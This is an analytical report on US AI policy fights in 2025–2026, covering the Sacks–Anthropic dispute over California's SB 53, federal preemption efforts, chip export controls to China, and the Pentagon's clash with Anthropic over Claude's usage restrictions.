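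Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The frustration behind the post had been building for months, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

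Clark called the attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas but saw some matters slightly differently, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Krishnan sided with Sacks, arguing that the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence.

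Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticized unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", which readers could easily take to mean Elon Musk's xAI. Hoffman disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk endorsed Sacks in one word, but the exchange did little to settle whether SB 53 hurt startups.

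The only detailed answer came from Amodei (2025) on October 21, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers and would gain nothing by damaging them. SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also quoted Vance's recent remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that the country should try to get more of the good and less of the bad, and wrote that it "perfectly captures our view".

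### Did SB 53 hurt startups?

Sacks's post was too short to make the case for regulatory capture properly, but there is a good one to make.

Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever a company's size. If a lawyer, an engineer and outside testing cost $1 million a year, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a startup with $10 million in revenue, but 0.014 percent for Anthropic as of October 2025. If each state writes its own rule, the startup may have to pay several times. A large company could therefore support a rule that costs it money and still benefit, because the rule costs its smaller competitors proportionally more.

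Fear helps such a company because frightened voters and politicians are more likely to demand rules. The investor Marc Andreessen had made this argument in 2023, warning of chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", according to Fortune (2023). Clark's fear of AI may be sincere and still be good for Anthropic's business.

Sacks also thought fear itself was harmful. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, and cited Stanford research on how optimism about AI varies between countries, as Fortune (2026) reported.

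SB 53 places few duties on startups, although it is reasonable to worry that AI regulation in general will burden them. A startup that builds a product on top of Claude or ChatGPT has no duties under the law. With revenue of $500 million or less, even a startup that trains its own frontier model mostly just has to publish basic facts, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

Industry lobbying on SB 53 also fits poorly with Sacks's account. If the bill had protected the biggest AI companies from competition, we would expect more of them to have supported it. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and civil society, labor and AI safety groups supported it alongside Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the technology-funded Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the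 technology trade associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

The three associations complained that SB 53 was too easy on small companies. They wrote that it should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful and potentially dangerous model. They had a point, because a dangerous model is no safer when its owner has little money. But other critics accused the bill of crushing startups, and applying the full rules to everyone would have created the burden that Sacks was worried about.

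Their other objections were more practical. They thought a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation. They also feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal the risk summaries that labs send to the state.

Sacks was also wrong that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state laws. States were already passing AI laws in large numbers before 2025, and the California Senate approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic's support may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, since he could point to a frontier lab that wanted the law, but that is a much smaller role than Sacks claimed.

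Three parts of Sacks's argument hold up better:

- SB 53 may give Anthropic an advantage over its large competitors. Anthropic already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, so the law mostly required it to continue. A lab that disclosed less would have more to change. Anthropic openly wanted "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory", which is what one would want out of either principle or self-interest.
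- The patchwork is real. New York's legislature had also passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, which the Assembly committee compared with SB 53. It gave labs 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A lab can handle two deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Fifty would be harder, especially if states also disagreed about what counts as an incident.
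- Size thresholds can discourage growth. On a Lawfare podcast, the technology policy specialist Matt Perault agreed that a startup subject to privacy laws with such thresholds might avoid growing too fast. This seems unlikely to matter much for SB 53, since a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a safety plan.

Colorado's 2024 law, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", gave Sacks a stronger example. MeriTalk reported that he complained about both states' laws on his podcast and said that state rules were encouraging "woke AI". Colorado later replaced its law with a narrower one. But neither Sacks in his post nor Amodei in his reply connected Anthropic with the 2024 law.

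By March 2026 Sacks had changed his accusation somewhat. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. This is partly fair, because Anthropic did want strict export controls and thought the law should eventually require safety tests if the evidence of danger grew strong enough. But SB 53 contains none of these measures.

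Sacks also admitted that Anthropic might have ideological reasons and might not be trying to shut out competitors. That is a large concession, because a company that wants rules it believes in is doing ordinary political advocacy, although startups would pay the same compliance costs either way. Amodei seems to have anticipated the accusation. "We don’t want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition," he told KQED when Anthropic backed the bill.

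### How much did Anthropic and the administration agree?

In his statement, Amodei listed many points of agreement with the administration. Anthropic had praised the AI Action Plan and supported Trump's efforts to expand the country's energy supply. Amodei had talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, and other executives had attended White House events on health care and education. The Pentagon, the General Services Administration and the Livermore laboratory used Claude or had agreed to try it. Amodei also rejected the claim that Claude was unusually left-wing, citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most of its main competitors.

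The list is accurate but mixes two kinds of evidence. Support for more power plants shows agreement about policy, while a contract mainly shows that an agency found the product useful. Every lab except Meta had won a similar award from the Pentagon.

Anthropic disagreed with the administration on at least three issues (state AI laws, chip sales to China and mandatory disclosure), and two of these disagreements concerned policies that Sacks personally promoted. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had disagreed with "a single proposed amendment" in the budget bill, meaning the moratorium. That may be true of the bill, but in the same statement he defended SB 53 and warned against "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips". Anthropic had also criticized the administration for allowing some chip sales to China and for leaving disclosure rules out of the AI Action Plan.

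The hostility was also personal. Nolan reported that Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". In September 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) said that Anthropic's public distance from Trump set it apart from its competitors. Sacks argued that the company had deliberately presented itself as "a foe of the Trump administration".

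Clark and Amodei were therefore right that they agreed with the administration on most subjects. This may not have counted for much, because every lab agreed with the administration on most of those subjects. An official deciding whether a company is an ally will pay more attention to cases where supporting the administration would mean giving something up.

Anthropic did not visibly lose any government business over the quarrel in 2025. Sacks denied a Bloomberg report that his criticism had led to federal scrutiny of the company, and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

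### The December order

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, circulating new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The language did not become law. On December 4, Amodei went to Washington to repair relations and met administration officials and senators from both parties (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*).

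A week later, on December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of "50 discordant State ones". It argues, among other things, that the patchwork of state laws is hardest on startups, as Sacks had argued in October. It also claims that Colorado's ban on discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

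An executive order can't preempt state law because it only instructs people who work for the executive branch. Trump could not order California to stop enforcing SB 53, though he could tell the attorney general to sue the state. The order is a set of ways to pressure states, each of which depends on someone else's power.

| Instruction | How it could weaken state laws | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
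| The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | A judge could strike down a law | The judge has to agree that the law is unlawful |
| The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" laws | It could warn states and suggest targets for lawsuits | Being on the list does not make a law invalid |
| Commerce must deny listed states some leftover money from a federal broadband program | States might repeal laws to get the money | Only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" |
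| Agencies must consider attaching conditions to other grants | A state might promise not to enforce a law while it receives a grant | Agencies need legal authority for the condition |
| The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | A valid federal rule could override state disclosure laws | Congress must have given the commission that power |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Companies could cite the explanation in court | Judges can reject it |
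| Sacks and Kratsios must draft a preemption bill | Congress could pass it | Congress can also ignore it |

The task force has two main constitutional arguments. It could argue that a state is regulating business beyond its borders, which the Constitution limits because it gives Congress power over interstate commerce. It could also argue that a state is violating the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. The second argument looks more threatening to SB 53, which works by making companies publish information. California could answer that the law only makes labs describe their own safety practices and lets them black out trade secrets and security details.

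Trump also barred Sacks and Kratsios from proposing a bill that would override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on what state governments buy and use. The bill would therefore be narrower than the slogan of a single national standard implies. The exceptions probably made a bill easier to pass, because child safety is politically awkward to oppose and data centers need local land and power.

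Eight days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first major AI company to publish one, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

### Preemption in late 2026

Congress had not passed a preemption law by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC had by then won a court ruling that a state AI law was invalid.

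Pressure may have done more than court rulings to change Colorado's 2024 AI law. xAI and the Justice Department sued the state over the law. Before any court ruled, the legislature rewrote it, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version had lost many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably contributed to the rewrite, but they don't fully explain it, because Colorado had already amended the law once.

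On July 1, almost four months after Trump's deadline, the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement. In it, the commission argued that federal rules override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The commission's reasoning would in any case be hard to apply to SB 53, which doesn't dictate a model's output.

The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations in March 2026. Members of Congress have since worked on two bargains that would each give the companies relief from state laws in return for federal rules.

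In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also write some existing federal AI programs into law. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53 covers two of those areas, so the bill's effect on it could depend largely on whether courts count an existing law as "new".

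In the Senate, Cruz has been negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would override state AI laws and require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still arguing about how much power the government should have.

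A power to block releases is much closer to Sacks's "permissioning regime" than anything in SB 53. In 2025 Cruz had tried to stop states from regulating AI without proposing much federal regulation instead. A year later he was helping to draft legislation stricter than the law Sacks had attacked. He may have concluded that Congress would not agree to preempt state laws without strict federal rules.

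Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan now wants "floor preemption". A federal floor overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones alone. For example, a federal ten-day deadline for labs to report an incident would override a state's 15-day deadline but not a 72-hour one. Someone would have to decide which law is stronger when one has a shorter deadline and the other has larger fines. States could also keep adding stricter rules, so the companies would still face some of the patchwork they had all asked Congress to remove.

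## Who got their way on chip exports?

Anthropic also fought the administration over chips, though its most powerful opponent on that issue was Nvidia, which wanted to sell AI chips to China. Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed export rules meant to prevent such sales, but by the end of 2025 Trump had sided with Nvidia.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in the first tier could buy advanced American chips fairly freely, while China and a few other adversaries in the third could not buy them at all. Most countries fell into the second tier, where each would have a cap on the chips it could buy. A ban on sales to China does little good if buyers elsewhere can pass the same chips on.

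The caps did not apply to small orders. As Anthropic explained in its March 2025 submission, a second-tier buyer could order just under 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. A smuggler with ten front companies could collect almost 17,000. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold but left the number to the officials who review buyers. It also wanted more money for enforcement and a requirement that high-risk countries sign anti-smuggling agreements before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips.

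OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but change which countries were in them. Under Lehane's proposal, the first tier would include every country that committed to democratic uses of AI and was unlikely to let chips leak. The second would shrink to countries with a record of leaks, and the country caps would end. China and the countries aligned with it would stay barred. Lehane described the rest of the world as the "Total Addressable Market", and more first-tier countries would have given OpenAI more places to build data centers and sell ChatGPT.

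In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked for this outcome. OpenAI was at least rid of the caps, but Anthropic lost the limits whose loopholes it had wanted to close.

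### Why the H20 mattered

Nvidia introduced the H20 chip in 2024 for sale to China. The company designed it to stay within American export limits, so it was weaker than the H100 for the initial training of a model. But it had high memory bandwidth, so it could read data from its memory very quickly.

Bandwidth matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again. Suppose the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 2,000 gigabytes a second. It can read the whole model 20 times a second, so it can't give a single user more than about 20 tokens a second, however fast it does arithmetic. Arithmetic speed matters more in initial training, because the chip processes a lot of text each time it reads the weights.

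By 2025, the distinction between training and running models had become less reassuring because of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and the developer then adjusts it to favor the ones that worked. A chip that is good at running models therefore also helps to improve them, which was Anthropic's technical reason for calling the H20 a loophole.

According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration halted H20 exports in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them. Anthropic had what it had asked for during those three months, but the timing alone doesn't show that its letter had any effect.

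### The H200 and the 25 percent charge

Trump went further in December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, and said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a chip powerful enough to train and run advanced models. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for H200 licenses with case-by-case review. Chinese buyers had to have procedures for screening their own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026).

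The government also took a share of the money. ArcaMax quoted Trump as writing that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says that the chips were to be routed through the United States and a 25 percent tariff collected there. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains this route. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government's share was $600 million. Like its equity stakes in some companies, the charge gave the government a direct financial interest in private business.

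Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the January decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It also describes the licenses as part of an arrangement between Washington and Beijing, so Trump may also have wanted the sales to help the trade relationship.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number sellers had requested, according to House committee documents cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Roughly 31 percent were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had pressed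 his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

Far fewer chips arrived than were licensed. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments, and several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that so large a share of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. His criticism of the approvals is fair, but the committee's figures are for licenses, not deliveries.

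### Dependence or scarcity

The best argument for selling is that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from someone, and if they can't buy from Nvidia, Huawei gets a captive market and the revenue to improve its products. Allowing sales sends the money to an American company, keeps Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software, and lets Washington threaten to cut off the supply. Huang argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The administration added that the chips it allowed were generations behind the newest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). That slightly overstated the gap for the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

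Anthropic made the opposite case in July 2025, when it objected to the H20 reversal. It said Huawei had chips with more raw computing power than the H20 but was struggling to make enough of them, and that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. American exports would therefore relieve a shortage, it argued, without persuading the Chinese Communist Party to give up on making its own chips. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave a stronger warning in January 2026, saying that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely.

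The case for selling chips to China depends heavily on whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose Chinese companies want a million chips and Huawei can make only 300,000. Another 300,000 from Nvidia would double China's supply, and Huawei would still sell everything it made. If Huawei could make a million, Nvidia's sales would largely replace Huawei's, and the dependence argument would be much stronger. So the shortage that Anthropic described in 2025 was a good reason to wait before selling.

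China's own policy also weakens Nvidia's case. By August 2026 Beijing was licensing H200 imports case by case, and Chinese-made chips dominated the market (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By rationing American chips, Beijing is plainly trying not to depend on them. Nvidia's defenders can reply that years of American controls pushed it to do this. They may be right, but selling more chips now seems unlikely to change that policy. The rationing also means that the sales did less harm than their critics feared.

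Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, claimed in April 2026 that chip controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). They had just come from a classified briefing, so outsiders can't check their evidence.

Neither company was disinterested. Nvidia would profit from the sales, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use the chips.

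### Nvidia's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic and Nvidia had argued publicly about chip exports since the spring of 2025. Anthropic defended the diffusion rule and cited cases in which smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bellies and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as tall tales and suggested that American companies should focus on innovation.

Nvidia was right that nobody moves a data center's worth of heavy servers under their clothes, but large-scale smugglers don't need to hide servers if they can order them openly and send them somewhere else. Commerce had opened an investigation of a Singapore company, Megaspeed, in 2024 over possible violations of this kind. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to a government statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from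 indirect access* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Even if Megaspeed did nothing illegal, the government was taking seriously a risk that Nvidia was mocking.

### Stargate UAE

OpenAI and Nvidia shared an interest in exporting chips to the Persian Gulf. In May 2025, the month that Trump toured the region and Commerce dropped the diffusion rule, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42. Nvidia would supply the chips. The United Arab Emirates had been in the diffusion rule's second tier, so a site that large might well have exceeded the rule's cap on chips. Even without the rule, the project needed American export licenses, and Commerce approved chip sales to G42 in November 2025.

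Anthropic had warned in March that model training might move to authoritarian countries, a concern that applied to projects like this one. It cited articles about the Middle East and argued that models trained or stored in such countries would be easier to steal. OpenAI argued in its own submission that American infrastructure abroad would keep other countries from building on China's.

The industry therefore had no single position on chip exports. OpenAI and Nvidia both gained from looser rules in the Gulf. On China, OpenAI wanted a complete ban and Anthropic wanted tighter controls, but Trump chose the policy favored by Nvidia, which sells chips to both. This is fairly strong evidence that the frontier labs did not run American technology policy. It is not evidence that companies in general lacked influence, since Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the world.

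### The rule of November 2026

Nvidia's advantage did not last. In November 2026, Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Five days later, the company said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. According to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026), Huang was back as chief executive by the end of the month, after Trump vouched for him. Nvidia also announced a larger export-control program just before Huang was due to testify in Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

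On November 16 the administration issued new controls, which took effect three days later. Sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s or more. This closes a gap in the older controls, which covered shipments to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in Malaysia.

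BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers the controls, took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too slowly on Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The administration formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule at the same time. The table shows where that left six of the labs' requests.

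| Request in March 2025 | Lab | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep three tiers, with more countries in the first | OpenAI | No tiers, but extra license rules for five countries with a high risk of smuggling |
| End country caps | OpenAI | No caps |
| Keep an existing license exception for chip manufacturing | OpenAI | Kept |
| Control the H20 | Anthropic | Halted for three months in 2025, then allowed again |
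| Review more of the small orders that could feed smuggling | Anthropic | Licenses required for the five countries, except for many sales to American companies |
| Control the export of certain model weights | Anthropic | Biden-era control removed |

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Singling out places where chips tend to be diverted resembles OpenAI's proposal for its second tier, and it also addresses the smuggling that worried Anthropic. But the move came 20 months after the two companies' letters and only days after a scandal, so the scandal is the more likely cause.

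Congress may now limit Trump's discretion. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip exports to adversaries (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). Sacks opposed the act. According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House by September to strip or soften the chip measures in the annual defense bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the measures.

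*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one the measures needed to join the bill. They would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration already bans those sales, so the measures would mainly stop Trump from changing his mind about Blackwell as he did about the H20. The H200 could still be sold case by case, if Nvidia decides to ship it again and Beijing lets it in.

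## Could the government make the labs do what it wanted?

In the chip dispute, the government decided which Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia and took a quarter of the price. People who think the state directed the AI industry see this as part of a pattern. Greg Ip, the Wall Street Journal's chief economics commentator, wrote in August 2025 that the United States was moving toward state capitalism, in which companies stay private but the government guides their decisions. His examples included Trump's demand that Intel's chief executive resign and the "golden share" that gave the government a veto over some decisions at U.S. Steel.

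Later that month, the government agreed to buy about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company under federal chip programs. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, but Intel is still unlikely to ignore a large shareholder that also writes its export rules.

The argument that the government could direct the labs is that they need chips, electricity, land, security clearances and federal customers, and officials control part of the supply of each. Officials may not have to make threats if executives can guess what would follow a refusal. This makes the theory hard to test, because a company may sign the same contract whether it is afraid or willing.

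| Tool | What the government can do with it | Use on the frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Make suppliers accept conditions | Neutrality rules for every lab that sells language models to agencies; "any lawful use" in Pentagon contracts |
| Exclusion | Keep a supplier out of government systems | Used on Anthropic |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company put defense orders first | Threatened against Anthropic |
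| Equity stakes | Gain votes and a share of the profits | None in 2025 |
| Export licenses | Block or delay sales abroad | Needed for OpenAI's Abu Dhabi project; Emil Michael threatened wider use in 2026 |
| Public pressure | Frighten customers and investors | Sacks, Hegseth and Trump all attacked Anthropic |

An equity stake would probably have been a weak tool against the labs. Intel was short of money in 2025, but the labs had plenty of private investors. The best test of whether the government could direct the labs is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials used or threatened to use several of these tools after the company openly refused their demands.

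### The demand for "any lawful use"

The July 2025 awards left open who would decide whether a military use broke a lab's rules, and the Pentagon raised the question that fall. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the record and describes most of the facts as undisputed.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. By January 2026 that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users typed and had no technical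 means of enforcing them. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both prohibitions in place.

The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses" while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

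Dario Amodei and Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, politely exchanged draft contract language by email from early December to early March. The public argument was sharper. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

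These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as too dangerous to keep and the other treats it as essential. The second would also have stretched the law, because a defense order normally gives the government priority in buying something a company already sells. Hegseth could have argued that he wanted the same model under a different contract, but he never tried it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted.

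### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's argument begins with accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress passes laws on surveillance and weapons, and courts enforce those laws, while Amodei is unelected. On this view, a supplier that adds its own prohibitions is making rules for the military, and the next supplier may add different ones.

Prohibitions are also vague at the edges. Suppose twenty drones are flying at a ship, and its defenses have to fire faster than a sailor can approve each shot. Lawyers could disagree about whether that is lethal autonomous warfare, and the crew would have only seconds to respond. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but no commander would want to depend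 on getting an exception that way.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The Pentagon also thought Anthropic was guarding against things the Pentagon did not plan to do. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

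Anthropic argued that it was only deciding what it would sell, not trying to run military operations. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Manufacturers often know better than their customers when a product will fail. He wanted the limit on weapons because Claude might make mistakes, and mistakes with weapons kill people.

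Amodei thought existing surveillance law had not been written for what AI makes possible. An agency may be able to lawfully obtain many small facts about a person, such as where their phone was on Tuesday or what they posted online. No agency could hire enough analysts to combine such facts for everyone in the country, so lawmakers had little reason to prohibit it. A model might do it at low cost. If so, a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it appears to. Parnell's assurance also helps Anthropic's case, because if the Pentagon wanted to do neither thing, it would have lost little by accepting the limits.

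The Pentagon had sound reasons not to rely on a supplier whose limits it could not accept, and Anthropic had sound reasons not to sell Claude for uses it considered unsafe. Neither side's reasons justified punishment. Two parties in that position would ordinarily stop doing business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

### What the other labs accepted

xAI agreed to all lawful uses, including on classified systems, a few days before Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work only hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It accepted a clause allowing all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Google followed in April, when The Information reported that it had agreed to any lawful government purpose on classified systems.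 Google's contract reportedly discouraged the same two uses but gave the company no veto.

OpenAI's limits sound much like Anthropic's. The main difference is who decides what the limits allow. OpenAI tied its limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy, which government lawyers interpret, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply even to lawful uses. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

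The Pentagon got its clause from three of the four labs to which it had given awards, but this is weaker evidence that the government steered them than it may seem. If Hegseth was right that the other labs had never raised Anthropic's concerns, he did not have to overcome much resistance. OpenAI's agreement is harder to explain this way, because it did want limits and signed the same day it saw what happened to Anthropic, which had held out for stronger ones.

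### The punishment

Trump acted first, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. In a social media post, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it did not help with the phase-out.

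A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

This ban on contractors was a far greater threat to Anthropic than losing its own contract, under which the Pentagon had initially committed only about $2 million. Read literally, the ban would have covered Google, which had its own Pentagon award and was one of Anthropic's largest investors. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

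Federal agencies quickly followed the president's direction. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", "[p]er POTUS". The Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use of the company's products.

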